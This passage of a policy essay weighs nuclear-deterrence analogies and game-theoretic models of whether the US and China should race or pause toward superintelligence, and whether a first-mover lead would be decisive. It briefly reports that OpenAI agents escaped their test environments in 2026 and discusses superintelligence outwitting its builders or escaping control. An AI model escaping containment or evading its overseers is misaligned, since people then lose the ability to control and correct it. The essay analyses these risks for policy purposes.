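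Knowledge alone didn't calm the rivalry either. Gilpatric's speech made the balance clearer, but *Are you really in a race?* suggests that Soviet leaders took it as a deliberate humiliation and that it may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Learning the truth reassures both sides only if neither is dangerously weak. If greater openness about AI showed that China was years behind, Chinese leaders might well feel less safe.

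### How AI differs from a stockpile

By the mid-1960s, satellite photographs showed how many missile silos a country had, though not how many warheads were inside. AI capability is much harder to observe. The Modern War Institute commentary describes how aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet test, and argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. Even the country that builds it might take a while to recognize what it has. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country owns, but the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers by getting more from its chips than they had expected. Fears of an AI gap like the missile gap could last much longer than four years, because no photograph would show whether the gap was real.

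Warheads also have no use except to deter or attack an enemy, so a country that builds fewer of them saves money and gives up nothing its hospitals or factories need. Companies and armies, by contrast, start using new AI systems almost as soon as they have them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contends that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too unlike nuclear technology to base policy on the comparison. Restraint is harder for governments with AI because stopping would have economic costs that a freeze on warheads never had.

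Nuclear weapons and AI also become dangerous at different points. Gibbons contrasts the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who can release a model that does harm later, when other people misuse it. She thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning against giving individuals so much responsibility. But nothing in the nuclear world closely resembles releasing a powerful model to the public. The Modern War Institute commentary adds the problem of alignment. Even the doomsday machines that people feared in the Cold War had no aims of their own, whereas a superintelligence might outwit its builders. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in 2026 during development, before anyone had decided to use them against an enemy. Stockpiling has no real equivalent, although warheads can be involved in accidents.

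Beyond some point, additional nuclear weapons stop mattering. Enthoven and Smith's figures level off because the Soviet Union had a limited number of cities. Nobody has found a comparable limit for AI. A better system might break defenses that the previous one could not, or help design an even better successor.

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of building AGI first is so large that the logic of mutual destruction no longer applies. It says each government would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first, a predicament it calls the "suicide region." It concludes that building more chips and bigger models brings a crash closer instead of creating stability. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, likewise rejects the idea that a balance of power will stabilize AI rivalry.

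Neither objection proves that states should stop racing. If AI competition has no plateau, one government could conclude that it must never slow down, while another could conclude that neither side should go any further. The Lowy article also claims that it is rational to ignore a risk of extinction because both countries share it. This goes too far, since the risk to each country is no smaller when its rival faces it too.

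Some experts doubt that an AI lead would be so final. Bracken writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find something better. The Modern War Institute commentary cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that general technologies such as electricity take decades to spread.

If AI leads are short-lived, a country that slows down for a year or two can recover, so a pause is less dangerous than the comparison with nuclear stockpiling implies. But if the first lead is permanent, the two sides never reach the stable balance that makes the Cold War an encouraging example. Defenders of the comparison need a narrow middle case, in which falling behind is disastrous but two roughly equal AI powers can still deter each other. They would also have to explain what would preserve each side's ability to retaliate,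 as missile submarines do for nuclear powers, since a country's superintelligence wouldn't necessarily survive an attack by a rival's or be able to strike back.

Existing nuclear arsenals may already protect a country from a rival with more advanced AI, as two Carnegie Endowment scholars argue in the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. If they are right, nuclear history is a reason to worry less about coming second in AI.

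### Copies and new designs

Comparing a pause to a halt in stockpiling has a more basic problem. By the 1960s, the thousandth warhead of a given type was much like the first, and its makers knew what it would do. Developing frontier AI means building systems whose abilities nobody fully knows in advance. The closest nuclear equivalent is inventing new kinds of weapon. In 1942 Werner Heisenberg could not assure the German government that a nuclear reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

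The AI equivalent of stockpiling would be running more copies of an existing model, which a pause on frontier development would still allow. A country could build data centers, put existing models into its factories and ministries, and improve its defenses against attacks by the other side's current systems. A country that paused alone would therefore be more like one that kept making its existing warheads but stopped designing new ones than like one that stopped making warheads in 1955. That could also be dangerous if the rival's next design made the old warheads useless, but it is a different danger, and we can't measure it by counting warheads.

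Explosive testing is a better guide to what stopping AI development might involve. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Neither Russia nor the United States carried out another full-scale test for at least three decades, and stopping did not leave either open to coercion. But they stopped when their designs were mature and they had little to learn from another test. A pause on AI would come while each new model was still much better than the one before, so governments would have far more to gain by breaking it.

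### What defenders can keep

Defenders of the comparison can reasonably argue that no great power should become so weak that a rival could attack it without fear of retaliation. For AI, the priority might be to protect nuclear forces, command systems and power grids from attacks the rival can already carry out. It is uncertain whether a country could do this without matching the rival's best model, and it may become harder as models improve.

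They can also accept Kreps's point about knowledge. For years the United States built weapons to counter an imaginary Soviet missile force because it couldn't see the real one. Gibbons wants to give the American government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and it could use some of that time to find out what China is actually building.

The nuclear record supports having enough weapons to deter an attack, keeping them secure, and knowing what the other side has. It gives little support for speeding up beyond that. The United States had enough long before its stockpile reached 31,000 warheads, and most of the extra warheads added very little safety. Nobody yet knows how much AI capability is enough, so the comparison can't show whether a country that pauses would fall behind in anything that matters.

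## When higher stakes lead states to cooperate and when they do not

A government that doesn't know how much AI is enough still has to compare the danger of falling behind with the danger of a disaster that harms everyone. Realists expect higher stakes to make rivals trust each other less, while supporters of coordination expect a large enough shared danger to bring them together. But "the stakes" can mean what the winner gains, what the loser suffers or how much a disaster would harm both, and each affects the decision to cooperate differently.

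### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Two states each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The status quo is worth 0 to each, winning the race is worth 1, and losing it is worth −1. If only one state races, there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster that costs both states C, and otherwise the racing state wins. If both race, the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and if they avoid it, each is equally likely to win. The average payoffs are as follows, with the first state's payoff first in each pair:

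| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0, 0 | −0.85 − 0.15C, 0.85 − 0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C, −0.85 − 0.15C | −0.2C, −0.2C |

When both race, the chances of victory and defeat cancel out, leaving only the expected cost of disaster.

Suppose C is 3. If its rival pauses, a state gains 0.4 by racing and 0 by pausing. If its rival races, the state loses 0.6 by racing and 1.3 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

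If C is 10, racing against a paused rival is worth −0.65, so a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too. If the rival races, the state does slightly better by racing (−2) than by pausing (−2.35). The game is now a trust dilemma, which is how Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when 0.65p ≥ 0.35(1 − p), which means p is at least 35 percent.

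The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when C reaches about 5.7. From there, pausing is a state's best choice if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. The confidence required is 8.5/C − 0.5, which falls from 100 percent to zero as C rises to 17. Above 17, pausing is best even if the rival is certain to race.

Doubling every payoff, including the cost of disaster, changes none of these choices. What counts is how bad a disaster would be relative to victory and defeat, so it doesn't help much to know that the stakes are enormous. Changing one payoff at a time, starting from C = 10, has very different effects:

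| Change | Best policy |
|---|---|
| None | Pause if the rival is at least 35 percent likely to pause |
| Victory is worth 2 instead of 1 | Race whatever the rival does |
| Defeat costs 10 instead of 1 | Pause if the rival is at least 87 percent likely to pause |
| Disaster costs 20 instead of 10 | Pause whatever the rival does |

If losing the race would be worse, a state will demand more confidence that its rival will pause before agreeing to pause itself, as realists expect. But this can't turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing. A bigger prize for winning can, because it can make a state prefer to race even when its rival has paused.

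The probability of disaster matters as much as its severity, C. If r is the chance that a state racing alone causes a disaster, racing against a paused rival is worthwhile only when C is less than (1 − r)/r. That limit is 5.7 if r is 15 percent, 19 if it is 5 percent, and 99 if it is 1 percent. Someone who thinks losing to China would be as bad as extinction is setting C at 1, and should want to race against a paused China unless the chance of disaster is above 50 percent.

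### A model of a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that joining one would be against each state's interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim with a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call for a ban, but their appendix contains the formulas, so readers can try other numbers.

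In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If a superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose C, measured relative to the value of a safe win. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead, and σ is technological uncertainty.

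Let s be the chance that the winner avoids disaster. Roussel and colleagues set it at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which gives racing a 15 percent risk. If both states follow the same policy, a state's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

with Δ negative for the state that is behind. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chance by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. With equal capabilities and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

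Two thresholds follow. A state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it will pause even though its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which pausing is best even against a racer |
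|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds," three of which appear in the first row. Below 1.6 the states are in Preemption, where a race is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing to trust each other. These thresholds are lower than the worked example's mainly because the difference between victory and defeat is 1 here and 2 there. On the worked example's scale they would be about 4 and 19, fairly close to its 5.7 and 17.

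The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap between the states. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both followed the same policy. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of winning. Above 3.6, the only stable outcome is that both pause. The gap therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach than at parity, but once they reach it, neither state has to trust the other.

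When the winner's advantage is smaller, a state loses less if its rival wins, so the risk of a less severe disaster is enough to make pausing attractive. More uncertainty (σ) has the same effect, because σ measures how much luck affects who wins, and a state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, even if both pause.

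In this model somebody always wins, so a "pause" is closer to careful development than to a ban. A laggard that honors a mutual pause will probably still lose, which gives it a reason to cheat that it wouldn't have if both countries really stopped. The model may therefore exaggerate Subversion. On the other hand, a state that secretly raced during a complete ban would be much more likely to win than the formulas allow.

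Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent gave disasters on this scale at least a 10 percent chance. Respondents estimated the overall danger from advanced AI, but the model should use only the extra danger from racing, which is smaller if careful development is also risky. The 15 percent figure also determines how much speed a racing state gains. Cutting it to 5 percent in the first row raises the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.9 but lowers the other threshold from 8.9 to 5.2.

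Nobody has measured C, so the model doesn't show which world the United States and China are in. Roussel and colleagues think that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as harmful, but concede that competition still dominates. Even so, their result refutes the claim that a moratorium must be against a state's interest.

### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

The model behind the Lowy Institute article's "suicide region" reaches the opposite conclusion. It comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan compares the state that deploys AGI first with the state that comes second. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D what a disaster costs each state, and I what the first state spends on deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect:

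Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, no matter how large D is.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AGI is safe, a disaster would lower both states' payoffs by 100, and deployment lowers the leader's by 1. A system worth only 2 gives the leader −19.4 and the follower −20, so a state would rather lead. If a disaster would lower payoffs by 1,000, the leader gets −199.4 and the follower −200, so a state would still rather lead. Without a rival, it would deploy only if the system were worth at least 26.25 in the first case and 251.25 in the second. With a rival, states prefer leading to following once the system is worth more than 1.25 in either case. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the higher threshold the suicide region,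 and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If a state's restraint would lead its rival to hold back too, it can get about 0 instead of −19.4. Tan's higher threshold is the value at which deployment becomes better than 0. So anywhere inside the suicide region, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy and wait if it expects its rival to wait. By the same algebra, a worse disaster widens the range in which both states would prefer to hold back.

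Tan defends the comparison by saying that it applies to a race already under way, where the rival's acceleration is the default. If China were certain to deploy an unsafe system next week, an American decision to wait would protect nobody. But many people use the result to argue that states can't stop racing, even though the model already assumes that the rival is racing. Tan also accepts that a leader could put safety first if it knew that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time.

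The cancellation can also fail if waiting delays the first deployment. Tan assumes that safety improves with research, so that π = 1 − e^(−λt) after t years. With λ at 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 37 percent after five years to 30 percent after six. If one state's waiting delayed the first deployment by that year, following would be safer than leading, and D would count against going first.

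Abraham and colleagues get both the hopeful and the pessimistic result from one model. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, which adds 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2 to its expected payoff. If the shared loss from acceleration is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large the loss.

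It remains stable because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to bring the full danger. A country facing an accelerating rival therefore suffers the same expected shared harm whether or not it accelerates, so that harm doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan's model. In the worked example, by contrast, a second racer raised the risk from 15 to 20 percent. If the risk stayed at 15 percent, a state would never do better by pausing when its rival was certain to race, even if C were a million. The confidence it needed that its rival would pause would still fall as C rose, from 57 percent at C = 10 to about 6 percent at C = 100.

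Whether higher stakes lead states to cooperate depends a good deal on how much danger a second project adds. It might add a lot if competition forced both projects to cut corners, or because two projects could fail instead of one. It would add little if the first project was already almost certain to lose control of its AI. A government that considers its rival reckless may think its own caution makes no difference, in which case only changing the rival's behavior would help.

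The older model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives pessimistic results for a different reason. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity and can't exceed 1. This means no team can consider a disaster worse than losing to the rival it hates most, at e = 1. The model also has no outcome in which nobody builds the AI. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, C is fixed at 0.

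Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how enmity between teams affects the chance of disaster, but it can't show what happens as the disaster gets worse. Suppose there are two teams with maximum enmity, and capability and risk-taking are equally important. If the teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and halving the enmity reduces it to zero. If they know all the capabilities, maximum enmity gives a 67 percent chance of disaster, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks.

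The models differ on the effect of a higher disaster cost, but in all of them a smaller advantage for the winner helps. In the worked example with C = 10, halving both the gain from victory and the loss from defeat would make pausing the best choice whatever the rival did. Tan proposes sharing the prize. With the earlier numbers and a disaster cost of 100, promising the follower about 49 percent of the benefits would remove the suicide region. Tan also proposes making a reckless developer post a bond worth twice the cost of the disaster. Tan admits that nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe, and no authority could collect it from the United States or China. A promise to share the prize would also be hard to enforce, since a state that had gained a decisive advantage could break it.

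The models also make different predictions about a smaller AI disaster that served as a warning. Tan expects it to change little, because the winner would still take everything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it could move two states from Preemption to Trust if both concluded from it that loss of control would be worse than they had thought.

### Choices made over time

AI development happens in stages, so a single choice describes it poorly. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and benefit from less advanced AI in the meantime.

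These interim earnings can make caution easier or harder. In the earlier example, acceleration adds 2 to a country's expected payoff when AGI arrives. If accelerating also earns an extra 0.5 in every round before that, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the shared cost has to exceed 6.5 for mutual caution to be stable. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to exceed only 2.5. In the model, cautious development can also earn more than acceleration, which would make restraint easier. That could happen if customers avoided unreliable systems, but the present market gives companies strong reasons to release better models quickly.

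*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. At high risk, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, but unrestrained racing is not.

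The boundaries depend on three things: how fast safety research advances as a share of the firms' top speed (g), how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), and how strongly its rival's progress lowers them (β). Racing and pacing are both equilibria when the effective rate of disaster lies between

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain because firms that slow to its pace give up less growth.

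The outcomes follow the same order as in the worked example, so the stakes still matter when the choice isn't one-off. Fudenberg and Koh get this result even though the only cost of disaster in their model is lost profits. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but in their model a lead never ends the race, because the firm behind can keep developing and catch up. If superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, a state that slowed down might never get the chance to catch up.

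Secrecy matters mainly when the risk is in the intermediate range. A firm that can hide new models from its rival for a while can build a lead before the rival responds. If that delay is too long, the firms can no longer sustain a slowdown. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain one regardless of the delay, because racing would be too dangerous even with a head start.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent and removes the risk of further disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. Firms develop the technology further when they compete for market share, but stop sooner when the danger is greater. In one example, the latest stopping point is about 1.0 units of progress when the firms split the market equally whatever they do, and 3.5 when the better system wins a larger share. Doubling the initial danger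 in the competitive case lowers it to 1.7.

But if firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection usually helps, though it can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information concerns knowing how capable a rival is, not whether it has stopped, so it is no reason for governments to avoid checking whether a rival is honoring a pause.

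Repeated interaction can also make rivalry worse. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

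### When rivals judge the danger differently

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues use a single value of C for both. Neither assumption is very realistic. In the worked example, if one state rates the harm from a disaster at 10 and its rival rates it at 3, the rival will race whatever happens. If the more worried state knows this, it will race too, although it would gladly have joined a mutual pause.

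If the worried state put the harm from a disaster at 20, it would pause anyway. Its rival would then race alone, with an 85 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of disaster for both. Raising one government's fear may therefore produce one-sided restraint instead of cooperation, so evidence of danger is more useful if both governments accept it.

Each state must also be confident enough that the other sees the same danger. Suppose both rate the harm from a disaster at 10, but each thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that its rival does. Each is also sure that an unworried rival would race. They need 35 percent confidence to cooperate, so both race even though they fear disaster equally.

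*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result when a rival might never stop. If firms have little confidence in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate confidence, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high confidence, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

A state may also think that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan shows that the value of going first then rises by D × (its own chance of safety − its rival's chance), where D is the loss from a disaster. If that loss is 100 and the state gives itself an 80 percent chance of safety and its rival 70 percent, going first is worth an extra 10. If deployment costs only 1, the state would deploy even a system of no economic value to stop its rival from going first. Both governments could believe that their own AI is safer, although at most one of them could be right.

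Here a worse disaster makes the race more intense. By the same formula, a state that thinks its rival is safer has a reason to let it lead, though few governments would believe this of a rival. More practically, sharing safety methods, as Rendall and colleagues recommend, could weaken the safety motive for racing by making the two states' chances of safety more similar, but it would not reduce the ordinary desire to win.

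### More players than two

States don't make decisions the way a single person does. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete for power on a four-year presidential cycle, which may favor policies that are bad for the country in the long run. In the worked example, suppose the cost of disaster to the country, C, is 10, but its leaders give that cost half its weight because they expect the disaster to come after they leave office. They will then act as if C were 5. If they also expect the benefits of winning to come while they are still in power, they will race even against a rival that is certain to pause.

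Companies have their own reasons to race, but according to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. These preferences match those in a trust dilemma. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. His concern makes sense for companies in different countries, but a government can make all the companies under its control stop at once.

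More rivals generally make restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent when enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's capabilities. Tan argues that the harm from a disaster still cancels out with more players, since everyone shares it.

As the group grows, a state can also be less confident that every rival will pause. A state that is 80 percent sure its one rival will pause is well above the 35 percent threshold at C = 10. With five rivals, each independently 80 percent likely to pause, the chance that all of them do is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, which is below the threshold. If one racer is enough to cause roughly the same danger and win the same prize, the state should then race.

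Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. This simplification is reasonable for now if Washington and Beijing can control the companies in their own countries. If several other countries came close to building superintelligence, the two governments would need to bring them into an agreement or stop them from going further.

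## Whether the first to superintelligence would dominate the rest

If several countries could build superintelligence within months of each other, being first might not be worth much. People who favor racing usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage and that its rivals could not stop it. The pressure to race depends heavily on whether both assumptions are correct.

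### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe a stage at which AI systems do AI research with no human help. They accept that the United States and China may be only months apart today, but think the first country to reach this stage could quickly leave its rival far behind.

To dominate, the leader would then have to turn its lead in AI into power over other countries. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists four ways enthusiasts expect this to happen. The leader might gain weapons and cyberattacks that nobody could resist, defenses that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, or propaganda tools that could reshape a rival's politics. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any single weapon than about a leader that could develop new ones faster than others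 could respond.

The first project to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest only if its lead became large, rivals failed to stop it, its makers kept control of the AI, and the AI could overcome the other side's nuclear weapons. If each condition has a 50 percent chance, given that the ones before it held, the chance of domination is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 41 percent. People who disagree only moderately about each condition can therefore disagree widely about how much there is to win. The same arithmetic applies to a rival's project, so a government that doubts it could dominate China also has less reason to fear that China could dominate it.

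### How long a lead lasts

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance would be enough for one country to dominate the rest. If levels of AI capability were numbered, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would then have to get far ahead of its rivals, which is harder than reaching a given level first.

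Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the first to superintelligence could dominate the rest. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Followers can train their own models on a leading model's answers (distillation). Governments can also steal the model. Security specialists rate AI companies on a five-level scale, whose highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. The usual estimate for the leading companies is level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't expect any quick fix to raise them to level 4 or 5. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, agree that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

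The gap between the United States and China also looks small. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind, and a year later Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to keep reaching milestones at about the same time and doubt that American export controls will prevent rough parity. But if companies kept their best models to themselves, the real gap could be larger than outsiders thought.

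A short lead could still matter if AI speeds up its own development, because the same lead in time would become a larger lead in capability. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this speedup are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering, although help from coding agents is not the same as research without people. If a follower stays three months behind while progress doubles in speed, the gap in capability grows to what used to take six months. At ten times the old speed, it would be two and a half years' worth.

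Theft does less to close the gap when progress is that fast. A stolen model is already out of date if the original improves every week, and the thief also needs computing power to run it. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, which would let it run many more copies of the same system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would give a country a decisive advantage only if the country kept control of its AI. Very fast improvement makes that less likely, as Katzke and Futerman also argue. Anyone who expects such improvement to produce a large lead should therefore also lower their estimate of the chance that the country keeps control.

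Even a controlled lead would take time to turn into military strength. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, think quick military dominance is unlikely because armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons. Robots are improving more slowly than software, so factories might not keep up with an AI's designs. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) accepts that many early leads bring only temporary gains, but warns that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader's advantage reinforce itself.

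A country that races may sacrifice a lot for something its rival soon copies if leads stay short and hard to use. But slowing down alone is far riskier if a lead of a few months could become unbeatable, and AI's growing role in AI research makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

James Fearon argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American wealth and military superiority haven't forced it to give them up, and Fearon sees no reason why extra wealth from AGI would change that. He thinks the outcome of a conflict between nuclear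 powers depends at least as much on which side cares more and will run greater risks as on which side is stronger.

To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously. If a rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the attacker has a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 200, it would need a 99.995 percent chance against each. If failures tended to happen together, complete success would be more likely, but so would a failure that left dozens of launchers intact.

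The defender can also make its weapons harder to find or destroy. Fearon suggests adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and hiding weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or even inside the attacker's own country. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of an enemy's antisubmarine forces. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer.

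A cyberattack could stop a rival from sending launch orders, but probably not for long, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Fearon proposes keeping nuclear command systems strictly separate from outside networks, and protecting radio orders with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. If the codes are truly random and operators use each one only once, even a superintelligent attacker could not break them, though a spy could still copy them.

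A rival could respond to missile defenses in many ways. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbits can change course at random, and decoys multiply the number of objects to track. If the defender might take over a missile's communications, the rival can program the missile before launch and cut contact. A country that lost faith in missiles could send undersea drones toward enemy ports or smuggle in small nuclear bombs along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses.

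Several of these countermeasures are alarming. A world in which nuclear powers hid bombs in each other's cities would be more dangerous than the present one, even if no country could dominate it. Fearon acknowledges that trying to restore deterrence could bring its own risks. Restoring it would also take time, and a government might not start until it had good reason to think its weapons were vulnerable.

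Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon relies too much on what people can imagine. Fearon thinks it's more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do than to try to define something we can't yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They write that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

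Fearon admits he has no answer to some possibilities, such as an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. But he thinks some limits would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because it doesn't have the information. He adds that if we assume AI with godlike powers, racing to get it first makes little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

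The objection does show that Fearon can't rule out a surprise, since any of his countermeasures might fail against a method nobody has thought of. But a government can't practice a disarming strike on a nuclear power. Its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an untested plan from a machine they didn't fully understand, and cautious leaders would probably refuse even if the plan would have worked. This is less reassuring about a superintelligence that had escaped control, which might act regardless of the danger to those cities. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own.

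If Fearon is right about the rest, a nuclear power can come second in AI and remain independent, so neither the United States nor China has to race to survive. But he does expect AGI to help early adopters take or hold territory that is less vital. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. That is a good reason to keep up in military AI, but a much weaker reason to risk losing control of AI in order to build superintelligence first.

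### What a smaller prize does to the incentives

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model their doubts by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, a state gets 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that whether racing is a state's best choice now depends on what its rival does.

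On these numbers, however, a state still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival is enough to make it race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact values, and a slightly lower value for racing alone does change the result:

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
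|---|---|
| 4 | No level is enough |
| 3 | Complete certainty |
| 2.5 | 67 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 33 percent |

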